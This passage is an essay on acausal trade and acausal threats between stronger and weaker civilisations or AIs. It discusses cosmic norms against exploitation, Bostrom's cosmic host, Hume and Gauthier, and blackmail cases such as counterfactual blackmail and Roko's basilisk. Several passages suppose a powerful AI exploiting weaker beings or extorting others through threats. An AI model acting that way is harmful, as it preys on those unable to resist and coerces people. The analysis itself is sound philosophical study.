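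If each trade takes a fixed amount of computing power, the smallest partners aren't worth trading with. If the stronger party uses 50 units to work out what a partner wants and whether that partner will give, no partner with fewer than 250 units is worth the effort. A norm that covers many partners at once would lower this minimum. If the same 50 units are enough for 1,000 similar partners, it falls to a quarter of a unit each.

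A stronger party might also be easily satisfied. Bostrom remarks that people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of 100 galaxies. Suppose a civilisation's utility is the natural logarithm of the number of galaxies it has. Giving up one galaxy out of 1,000 lowers its utility by about 0.001, whereas giving up one out of two lowers it by 0.69, so a rich civilisation loses little by being generous. But an extra galaxy would also raise its utility by only about 0.001, so offering it more galaxies would give it little reason to trade.

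The weaker party does better to offer something that the stronger party can't produce in its own region. For example, the stronger party may care how the weaker party treats the beings in the weaker party's region. Resources elsewhere can't substitute for that treatment, so the value of the offer needn't shrink with the weaker party's resources. A young civilisation may also control more than it seems to. Humanity is mostly powerless beyond the thin crust of one planet, as Bostrom notes, but a superintelligence that humans built might shape a much larger region. Distant powers with preferences about that region could care a good deal about what humans build.

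### A norm as insurance

Many weak beings have nothing to offer. One commenter on Critch's essay proposed that the cosmic Schelling answer is that exploiting sentient beings who have no effective power is *good*. Critch disagrees. He thinks sentient beings would generally like a kind of cosmic insurance contract to protect them in case they become powerless later, so they would say that merciless exploitation is bad and expect most others to say the same. He calls this speculation and is less sure of it than of the norm against stealing. He hopes a substantial number of beings would adhere to the norm against exploitation, but he isn't at all confident about how many would.

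Exploiting someone takes resources as well as computing power, so "weak" and "strong" here cover both. Suppose a civilisation doesn't yet know its rank. It has a 10% chance of being weak, in which case it loses 100 if others exploit it. If it is strong, it gains 5 by exploiting others. If everyone keeps a norm against exploitation, the civilisation avoids an average loss of 0.1 × 100 = 10 and gives up an average gain of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The norm is worth 5.5 to the civilisation, so it should want it.

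Once the agent learns that it is strong, the norm no longer protects it from anything, and following the norm leaves it 5 worse off. It is like a homeowner who learns that her house will never burn down but still owes the insurance premiums.

An updateless civilisation keeps to the norm even after learning that it is strong, because it follows the policy that had an expected value of 5.5 before it learned its rank. A civilisation that isn't updateless will keep to the norm only while it is unsure of its rank. With these payoffs, it should favour the norm if its chance of being weak is above 5/105, or about 4.8%.

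Even weak evidence can reduce that uncertainty below the threshold. A civilisation that starts with a 10% chance of being weak needs only one observation that is 2.3 times as likely for the strong as for the weak. Being able to simulate a particular partner shows that it is stronger than *that partner*, but is much weaker evidence that nothing else is stronger still. It might also be strong now and weak later, which is the possibility Critch has in mind. So one-way simulation doesn't necessarily remove the motive for insurance, but a civilisation that had surveyed a great many others and found none to match it would have little reason to insure itself.

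The calculation also assumes that either everyone keeps the norm or nobody does. But a civilisation chooses only for itself, and its restraint protects it only if stronger parties are more likely to spare it when it shows restraint. If c is the increase in that probability, restraint is worth 10c − 4.5, which is positive only when c is above 0.45. Among updateless agents who reason alike, c might be close to 1. Between a civilisation and a far more powerful mind that reasons differently, c could be close to 0, and restraint would then give the civilisation almost no protection.

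Updatelessness also has a weakness, because the result depends on what the agent believed "beforehand". An AI built by the leading power of its world might start out believing it has only a 2% chance of being weak. The norm would then be worth 2 − 4.9 = −2.9 to it, so exploiting weaker agents would look like the best policy given its initial beliefs.

Bostrom sees the same difficulty with cosmic norms. Some prudential reasons to respect them may depend on particular kinds of uncertainty, so a later, better-informed humanity might no longer have those reasons. He compares this to choosing rules behind a *veil of ignorance*, before people know their own position. A moral being might prefer humans to make certain choices while still behind the veil, because self-interest and morality agree better then. By the same reasoning, the weaker party's best hope is that the stronger party bound itself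 early, while it was still uncertain about its position.

A commenter on *Acausal normalcy* thinks that interest in cooperation fades gradually as power grows. A powerless agent would gladly cooperate to avoid being crushed, while an all-powerful being that knew it was all-powerful would probably have no interest in cooperating. The commenter doubts that any being could be both all-powerful and certain of it. Uncertainty about their rank makes powerful beings more cooperative. Norms of pride and honour might do the same, by leading some beings to punish defectors even when doing so leaves them worse off. But the commenter sees no reason why these effects should exactly cancel the effect of power.

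Greater power may also make exploitation more tempting. A stronger party that could create agents with exactly its own values, like the civilisation in Wei Dai's example, could make full use of everything it seized, so it might gain 50 by exploiting others instead of 5. It would then want the norm only if its chance of being weak were at least one in three, rather than one in 21.

### Stronger observers

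Even a party that knows of nobody stronger may wonder whether something stronger is aware of it. In Critch's exchange about the powerless, his opponent observed that no mighty civilisation has arrived to make humans treat the sentient beings on Earth better. Critch answered that Earth may well be inside a simulation or something like one, and that the observers might consider humanity more or less of a threat depending on how it treats those beings. If Earth is not being observed in this way, humans may still eventually meet aliens who judge them by their record.

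The commenter wasn't reassured. Observers who could stop the suffering on Earth but don't would bear more responsibility for it than humans do, and evidently don't care enough. The first powerful aliens that humans meet would also probably be unusually expansionist. If one civilisation in ten expands, and each fills 1,000 times as much space as a civilisation that stays at home, expanders hold more than 99% of all occupied space. Civilisations that trade acausally never meet, but expanders would still hold most of the resources available for trade. Critch accepts that violent invasions probably happen, and claims only that they are wrong according to the cosmic answer.

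A stronger party might care about observers even if it thought they were unlikely. Suppose exploiting a weaker party gains it 5, but an observer would respond by shutting down its world, a loss of 1,000. It should then hold back if the chance of this is above 0.5%. But it has to subtract the chance of an observer that would punish restraint just as severely. If it puts the two chances at 3% and 2.8%, restraint saves it an average of only 2, which is less than the 5 it would gain from exploitation.

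An observer could prefer that those it watches not restrain themselves. Critch distinguishes a simulation, which copies some other world, from a *vivarium*, which houses new forms of life for its makers' entertainment or research. If he were in a simulation, he might act as though he weren't, to help the makers get an accurate copy. A stronger party that did the same would have no new reason to be kind. In a vivarium, Critch might look for signs of what the makers expected of him. He thinks Earth is more likely to be in a vivarium, because many more vivariums than simulations are possible. Another commenter considers a simulation more likely, since civilisations elsewhere would have good reason to find out how a universe with our laws of physics develops.

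Critch thinks that a civilisation's behaviour has consequences when other beings prove things about it, even if they never simulate it. He thinks this effect is stronger than that of simulations, which he regards as a special case of proofs. If he is right, a stronger party can't dismiss the argument by convincing itself that its world is real, because something elsewhere may still be reasoning about it and acting on the conclusions.

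A stronger party's equals, as well as its superiors, could observe how it treats the weak. Bostrom suggests that one powerful civilisation may want another party to act in a certain way because it believes a third is modelling that party and will respond. The stronger party's peers would like to know whether it keeps agreements that nobody can enforce, and its treatment of the weak is some evidence of this. All acausal agreements are unenforceable, so a party that cheats those who can't retaliate would make a poor partner even for its equals. But a good enough model of the stronger party would show its peers directly how it treats peers. Many people are scrupulous with business partners but indifferent to livestock, and a peer that knew a civilisation made a similar distinction could trade with it safely.

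### The cosmic host

Bostrom uses the term *cosmic host* for the entity or entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. The host might consist of civilisations that span galaxies, the operators of simulations, superintelligent AIs or gods. He thinks it probably exists, because there are several independent ways it could. We may be in a simulation, the universe may be infinite or very large, there may be many universes, or some religion may be right. Humans might also create a member of the host.

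The members could share norms, much as countries have the Geneva Conventions. Their goals might have converged as they developed, or they might coordinate by modelling each other's choices. Bostrom concludes that humans have moral and prudential reasons to respect these norms, and to build a superintelligence that respects them. He recommends "an attitude of humility". His argument is about humanity, but it applies to any civilisation that may have a more powerful one above it.

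In *God, the Cosmic Host, and AI Creation* (2024), Lincoln Cannon, who has his own argument for belief in God, welcomes the paper. He thinks it is incoherent to trust in a superhuman future for humanity while doubting that superhuman intelligence already exists. His argument supports the existence of a host, but a stronger party deciding how to treat a weaker one also needs to know what the host wants.

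A longer and more sceptical reply, *What can we say about the cosmic host*, sets out what Bostrom's argument assumes. Rationality must be a useful guide to how such beings think. Some of them must be able to coordinate on a large scale, and they must have stable preferences about the cosmos. Some of those preferences must give others a reason to comply, and a superintelligence must be able to discover them. If each assumption had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be about a third. The norms would also have to protect the weak.

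The reply describes many advanced civilisations that would be no use as guardians. Some might be indifferent to what happens elsewhere, or hide because they fear conflict. Others might sleep for billions of years until a colder universe makes computing more efficient, meanwhile doing little except guarding their own resources. The futurist John Smart has proposed that the most advanced civilisations would avoid influencing others, because contact would make them more alike and destroy a valuable diversity.

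Even an active host might not have norms in the ordinary sense. The reply defines a norm as a standard that holds because several parties expect each other to comply, and calls a rule "domination" if it holds only because a stronger party can impose it with negligible effort. If one civilisation is far stronger than the rest, the "cosmic norms" may just be its orders. The weaker civilisations could still do well if it wanted them spared, but nothing would oblige it to keep sparing them.

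The reply then suggests norms that might appeal to a wide range of minds, such as giving some moral weight to every being whose welfare matters, or putting the reduction of extreme suffering first. Either norm would protect the weak. But the suggestions are for agents that are already reflective and cooperative, so they don't explain why a stronger party would become that way.

### Who counts as a party?

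The reviewer who brought up the logarithmic spirals also questions how kind a norm-following AI would be to humans. The usual reason to be nice to others is that they will be nice in return, but this matters less to agents that already have less to fear from others. It is also unclear who the relevant "others" are, and humans may not be advanced enough to be among them.

Another commenter on Critch's essay thinks that coordination norms clearly make sense between parties whose power differs by no more than a few orders of magnitude, and perhaps only if they can communicate or change their strategies in response to each other. The commenter finds it fairly convincing that one should respect the boundaries of somewhat less capable beings. But the argument seems to fail somewhere along the commenter's list of other living things, which runs from chimpanzees and pigs through ants to grass.

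Critch replied that the boundaries of grass matter much less than those of humans, but still matter. Treating a small number as zero has serious consequences when the quantities become large. The commenter found this reasonably compelling. A third person objected that if grass has any value, enough grass must outweigh a human. Critch asked why the value of additional grass couldn't diminish. The objector answered that philosophers had tried that kind of solution on a well-known puzzle in population ethics, and that it fails there.

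For the weaker party, how much the stronger one cares about its losses matters as much as whether it cares at all. In the insurance example, exploitation takes 100 from the weak party and gives 5 to the strong one, so the strong party will hold back if it counts the weak party's losses at more than a twentieth of its own. A weight of a hundredth would be too small. A strong party that places "almost no value" on the weak will therefore spare them only when it gives up very little by doing so.

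Being counted doesn't guarantee much influence either. Bostrom lists several ways in which the host might weigh its members, including one vote per civilisation and one vote per joule of free energy. If nine civilisations have 1 joule each and a tenth has 991, the tenth gets 10% of the votes under the first rule and 99.1% under the second. Bostrom thinks newcomers have no right to insist on whichever scheme they find fairest.

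Critch thinks it is cosmically bad to permanently exclude any class of intelligent systems, human or AI, from the circle of potential partners, but good to be cautious at first about whom one accepts. He leaves readers to derive both answers for themselves. A commenter asks what would make a great coalition recognise creatures like us as worthy agents. People see nothing wrong with "stealing" from oysters or mitochondria, and the coalition might see humans the same way.

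Another commenter suspects that a party must be able to model the acausal economy before it can take part. If so, many weak civilisations will be left out of any bargain. They could still be protected, as cattle are by cruelty laws they had no part in writing, but their protection would depend on what the participants happen to care about.

The reviewer adds that humans may already have made themselves defectors by how they treat animals, leaving others free to defect against them. A stronger party could well have a policy of sparing only those who spare beings weaker than themselves. Most weak civilisations are stronger than some other beings, so they could qualify even with nothing to trade. They would have to know or guess the policy, and it would count against a civilisation with factory farms.

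### Hume and Gauthier on the weak

David Hume discussed a version of this problem in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagined a species of rational creatures living among humans, but so much weaker in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought the laws of humanity would bind us to treat them gently, but that strictly speaking we would owe them no justice, and they could own no property against our will. In his view, the rules of justice arise because they are useful to those who keep them, and the strong would gain nothing by extending them to such creatures.

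A stronger party could show the gentleness Hume describes without getting anything in return, but only if it had something like human sympathy. Hume didn't think even sympathy was dependable. He noted that Europeans, convinced of their superiority over the people they called Indians, had thrown off the restraints of justice and even of humanity in dealing with them.

David Gauthier reached a similar result in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), where he tried to derive morality from the bargain that rational, self-interested people would strike. His rational agents keep their agreements with others who are disposed to do the same. But the bargain is for mutual advantage, so it leaves out those who can't contribute to it. Gauthier accepted that animals and people born with severe disabilities fall outside a morality of this kind. He also accepted that, between unequals, one party may gain most by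 coercing the other, and that his theory then gives it no reason to refrain. Many of his readers have rejected the theory as an account of morality for this reason, but it is harder to dismiss as a prediction of what a purely self-interested stronger party would do.

Hume imagined rational creatures who live among humans but are too weak to resist them, so humans can take whatever the creatures have. An acausal partner is out of reach, so the stronger party can't seize its territory or force it to do anything. If the weaker party controls something the stronger one values, it is better placed than Hume's creatures, because the stronger party can get that thing only if the weaker one chooses to provide it. Beings inside the stronger party's own territory have no such protection. They depend on its sympathy, its wish for insurance, or someone further away who cares what happens to them.

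## Does the imbalance expose the weaker party to threats?

A stronger party that can't seize what the weaker one controls can still try to get it by promising something the weaker party wants or threatening something it would hate. Threats are possible even at a distance. A society that values happiness above everything would hate for misery to exist in a place it could never visit, and whoever controlled that place could create some. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* notes that simulation can leave parties worse off by enabling new threats. Being easy to model may therefore be dangerous as well as useful.

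### When a threat pays

*Factors of extortion scenarios* starts with a case in which Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money and $500 of her own, and she threatens to press it unless he sends her $1,000.

Suppose Alice will press the button if Bob refuses, and Bob gives in with probability q. The threat earns her an average of 1,000q − 500(1 − q), which is positive if q is above one third. She therefore needs some ability to predict him. If Bob considers only the money at stake now, he should pay when he believes she is more than 10% likely to press the button.

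Threats work best when the threatener could gain much more than it risks, the target would save little by resisting compared with what it risks, and the harm falls mostly on the target. Alice's threat fits all three conditions well. But once Bob has refused, pressing the button would only cost her $500. Like a stronger party that has already received its gift, she will follow through only if she has bound herself or is following a policy she chose earlier.

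Unlike someone making an ordinary threat, a distant party can't tell its target what it wants. Its threat can influence the target only if the target works out on its own that the threat exists, what would satisfy the threatener, and what will happen otherwise.

### Targets that pay and targets that refuse

In a case Soares and Fallenstein call *counterfactual blackmail*, an AI agent has made a fortune on the stock market. A researcher with a reputation for honesty obtains the agent's source code and can predict its behavior perfectly. The researcher also has a computer virus that would crash the market, costing both of them at least $150 million. Once deployed, the virus stays dormant for a day, and the agent can stop it only by paying $100 million. The researcher is very cautious and will deploy the virus only if the agent is almost certain to pay.

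Once the virus is in place, a causal reasoner pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher predicts this and so deploys the virus, but wouldn't deploy it against an agent they expected to refuse. An updateless agent therefore adopts a policy of refusing even if it sees the virus, as though it couldn't tell whether the virus was real or only part of the researcher's prediction.

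The researcher's ability to predict the agent endangers the agent only if it would give in to a threat. If the agent would refuse, accurate prediction protects it, because the researcher can see that the threat would fail. *Factors of extortion scenarios* mentions the argument that one-sided prediction favours the worse predictor for this reason, as in the number game. But the paper finds no obvious solution even when both parties can predict each other perfectly. The threatener might give up because the target will refuse, or the target might give in because the threatener is committed.

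Soares and Fallenstein illustrate a further weakness of evidential reasoners with a case that involves no threat. An agent thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would lose it $150 million. A researcher finds out whether the scandal is real and predicts whether the agent would pay $100 million if it received a certain message. The researcher sends the message only if either there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. The message explains all this and asks for the money.

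An evidential reasoner pays because paying is evidence that there is no scandal, even though it does nothing to prevent one. On average it loses 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = $100.2 million, while an agent that refuses loses only 0.004 × 150 = $0.6 million. Anyone who can set up a situation in which giving would be good news can therefore exploit a party that gives for that reason.

### Commitments that come too late

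A causal reasoner that considers blackmail before anyone has its source code would bind itself to refuse. In *retro blackmail*, the researcher first copies the agent's original program. The agent then has a chance to rewrite itself, and the researcher decides afterward whether to deploy the virus.

The agent would do best to rewrite itself to refuse to pay. The researcher could predict this from the original program and would leave the agent alone. But a causal reasoner thinks nothing it does now can affect what the researcher's copy will do. If the virus is coming anyway, being able to pay saves the agent $50 million. Soares and Fallenstein note that such an agent might pay $49 million to avoid the change that would protect it.

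Choosing a whole policy doesn't help if the agent still treats the researcher's prediction as fixed. The agent must recognise that the copy reasons the same way it does, so if it decides to refuse, the copy will have decided to refuse too.

A stronger party might reconstruct a weaker civilisation from its early history, before anyone there had thought about threats. The civilisation's later decision to refuse threats would then protect it only if the stronger party could foresee that decision.

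Paying causes the virus to stop, whereas giving in to a truly acausal threat has no effect on the party making it, because that party is beyond reach. A causal reasoner therefore ignores such threats, just as it ignores acausal offers, unless it suspects that it is inside the other party's simulation. Apart from that case, acausal threats can influence only agents whose reasoning also makes them open to acausal trade.

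### Is it rational to refuse?

*On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares, describes someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 and who will never face a similar choice again. The critic thinks this person should obviously pay. The blackmail has already happened, so avoiding it isn't an option. The blackmailer predicts people very well but not perfectly, so even someone who always refuses could end up in this position.

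The best policy to choose in advance also depends on how often the blackmailer mispredicts. Suppose the blackmailer demands $1, ruin means losing $1 million, and the probability of a misprediction is e. Someone who would pay loses an average of 1 − e dollars, and someone who would refuse loses an average of 1,000,000e dollars. Refusing is better only if the blackmailer is wrong less than about once in a million. An updateless agent might therefore pay the dollar too, and the two sides disagree only if prediction is almost perfect. In counterfactual blackmail, where the demand is two thirds of the threatened loss, refusing is better as long as the error rate is below 40%.

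The critic also suggests that a vengeful streak can deter blackmail. If the victim would rather bring the blackmailer down than submit, refusing is the best response even after the demand arrives, so a causal reasoner will refuse too.

A target doesn't always have to refuse. Samin's *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* recommends giving in with a probability just low enough that making the threat doesn't pay, much as the agent in the number game could accept an unfair demand some of the time. Suppose the researcher with the virus cared only about average profit. If the target paid with probability q, the threat would earn an average of 100q − 150(1 − q) million dollars, so the target could pay almost 60% of the time without making the threat profitable. Against a researcher who made the threat anyway, the target would lose about $120 million on average, instead of the $150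 million it would lose by always refusing.

The target can safely give in to threats much less often if the threatener loses little by carrying them out. If the researcher stood to lose only $1 million when the virus went off, the target could safely pay only about 1% of the time. Samin advises a target that knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs to refuse. A weaker party thinking about a distant stronger one will usually lack that knowledge.

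Refusal deters only threateners that take it into account, as DiGiovanni argues in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023). Suppose 80% of targets would give in to the virus threat. A researcher who checks each target first, and threatens only those who would pay, earns an average of $80 million per target. Threatening everyone without checking earns 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 150 = $50 million, because the researcher loses $150 million whenever a target refuses. Checking seems better, but it gives targets a reason to start refusing, and if they all did, the researcher would earn nothing. The researcher might therefore commit to threatening everyone, hoping targets will see that refusing no longer protects them.

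Each side wants the other to adapt to it, which is the problem behind commitment races. DiGiovanni argues that being updateless doesn't settle which side will give way. If each side ignores the other's commitments, both might hold firm, and the threatener would then carry out the threat. A commenter on Samin's post makes the same point and adds that some factors, such as cooperation among targets, might favour the targets, while others might favour the threateners.

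Updateless reasoning could also restrain the threatener. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that an updateless party might never make threats, because before it knew its position, it was as likely to be a target as a threatener. Neither this reasoning nor the insurance motive for sparing the weak will restrain a party that was confident of its strength from the start.

### Does ignorance protect the weaker party?

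In these examples, the target understands the threat. *Worrying less about acausal extortion* (Raemon, 2023) argues that acausal threats don't work on humans because humans understand so little about whoever might make them. The post quotes a 2014 statement by Eliezer Yudkowsky about the best-known example, *Roko's basilisk*, a 2010 thought experiment in which a future AI supposedly has an incentive to harm people who imagined it but didn't help to create it. Readers of LessWrong, where the thought experiment appeared, broadly rejected the argument because the AI would have no real reason to carry out the threat.

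Yudkowsky explains that a threatener would most like its target to believe the threat and give in, without the threatener having to use any resources to carry it out. It has a reason to follow through only if the target can distinguish threateners that follow through from those that don't. Someone who vaguely imagines a powerful mind can't do this. Yudkowsky thought that nobody on Earth knew enough to give such a mind that incentive, even if they tried. Two AIs that knew each other very well might be able to create it, but a potential victim has no reason to try.

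One commenter on Raemon's post asks whether following through on a threat might still be worthwhile if it made the target slightly more likely to give in. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* (2026) argues that a target doesn't need a detailed model of a vast mind, because most of what goes on in that mind has no bearing on this one decision. It adds that if a simple understanding of other minds is enough for shared norms, it should also be enough for threats.

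A coarse model can be enough to predict a single decision, but the target's belief also has to depend on what the threatener actually does. Suppose the threatener gains 100 if the target gives in, and loses 1 by carrying out the threat. If a policy of following through makes the target 2 percentage points more likely to give in, the threatener gains 2 on average, which is more than the policy can lose. The policy gains nothing if the target would have had the same vague fear anyway, as when the fear comes only from imagining what powerful minds might do. Such a fear also gives the target no way to choose which of many imaginable threateners to obey, and they might make opposite demands.

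The comparison with norms is harder to answer, because stronger parties also have no incentive to reciprocate if the weaker party can't tell which stronger parties do. The same ignorance that prevents trade therefore also protects the weaker party from threats.

Both parties to a trade benefit if the weaker one can tell who reciprocates, whereas the potential target of a threat gains nothing by learning which threats are real. The target can also refuse, because nobody gains by threatening those who refuse, and this argument is as short as the one for giving in. A norm against threats would also benefit most parties. But much stronger parties might apply such a norm only among themselves, a possibility that *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* also raises.

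If ignorance protects the weaker party, learning more could be dangerous for it. In *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, Kosoy proposes a field called *metacosmology*, the study of what kinds of universe produce intelligent life and what the minds in them value. She thinks this knowledge could be useful but hazardous, so people would need to commit in advance not to give in to blackmail from potential simulators.

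Ignorance may protect a civilisation from threats, but it may lose that protection as its computing power grows. Another commenter on Raemon's post agrees that acausal extortion between humans and AIs probably doesn't work, but worries about what happens after people have built advanced AI, whether or not it shares human values. A successor able to make good acausal trades might also know enough to be worth threatening, and would then need a sound policy for dealing with threats.

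Critch argues in *Acausal normalcy* that people pay too much attention to worst-case partners. Several people had told him that thinking about acausal trade had harmed the mental health of people they knew. He blames the way others had framed the subject, and says that concentrating on the worst trades is a poor way to find good ones. The kind of embargo he imagines might also deter threats. If civilisations refused to deal with anyone who made threats, a threatener could lose overall even when its targets gave in.

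Raemon gives a practical reason not to keep thinking about acausal threats. If they don't work, worrying about them is a waste of time, and if they do, thinking about them probably makes a person more vulnerable.

### Telling a threat from an offer

A party that refuses threats must be able to recognise them, or it will refuse offers too. Threats and offers both have the form "do this, or I will do that". *Extortion and trade negotiations* distinguishes them by comparing each outcome with a *default*, which is what would happen if nobody made any demand. In extortion, giving in leaves the victim worse off than the default, and carrying out the threat leaves both sides worse off than the default. In a trade negotiation, each side threatens only to walk away.

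People often disagree about what the default is. If a company wants to cut pay, the union may say the default is the pay its members have always had. The managers may say the default is that the company makes a profit, which in a declining industry means lower pay. In the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans took the default to be a Cuba without nuclear missiles. The Soviets thought the default was that countries could put missiles on their allies' territory, as the United States had done in Turkey.

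The default isn't always what would otherwise have happened, either. *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* gives the example of someone who will save a drowning child only for $1,000. This seems like blackmail even if the person would otherwise have walked past, because people *should* save drowning children. Berman (2010), in *Blackmail*, describes the general rule that a threat is ordinarily permissible only if the threatened act is. He calls threatening a permissible act bargaining and threatening an impermissible one extortion. But the rule has exceptions, since someone may be free to reveal a secret and still do wrong by demanding money to keep it. Distant civilisations might also disagree about what is permissible.

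Kosoy herself defines a threat without mentioning permissibility, as an attempt to shape others' incentives so that they would be better off committing in advance not to go along with it. The researcher's demand is a threat by this test, because an agent that had committed to refuse would never have faced it. A bank that will repossess a house if the owner stops paying the mortgage isn't making a threat, because nobody would lend to a borrower who had committed not to pay. The drowning child is still a difficult case, because whether it helps to commit not to pay depends on whether the rescuer would then save the child for free.

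Offers and threats can also be hard to tell apart in acausal trade. Suppose a stronger party treats the animals in its region well if the weaker party gives it 10% of its resources, and badly if it doesn't. This is an offer if the stronger party would otherwise have treated the animals badly for its own convenience, and a threat if it would otherwise have treated them well. The stronger party's policy is the same in both cases, so the weaker party could predict it perfectly and still not know whether it faced an offer or a threat.

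A stronger party could also disguise a threat by making itself into the kind of agent that mistreats animals by default. A commenter on Samin's post raises a similar problem. Drivers swerve to avoid falling boulders, so agents have an incentive to look like boulders. Samin replies that a driver should swerve for natural boulders, but not for those that someone created to influence drivers. To apply this rule, the weaker party would have to know why the stronger one came to behave as it does. That requires more knowledge than predicting whether the stronger party will reciprocate.
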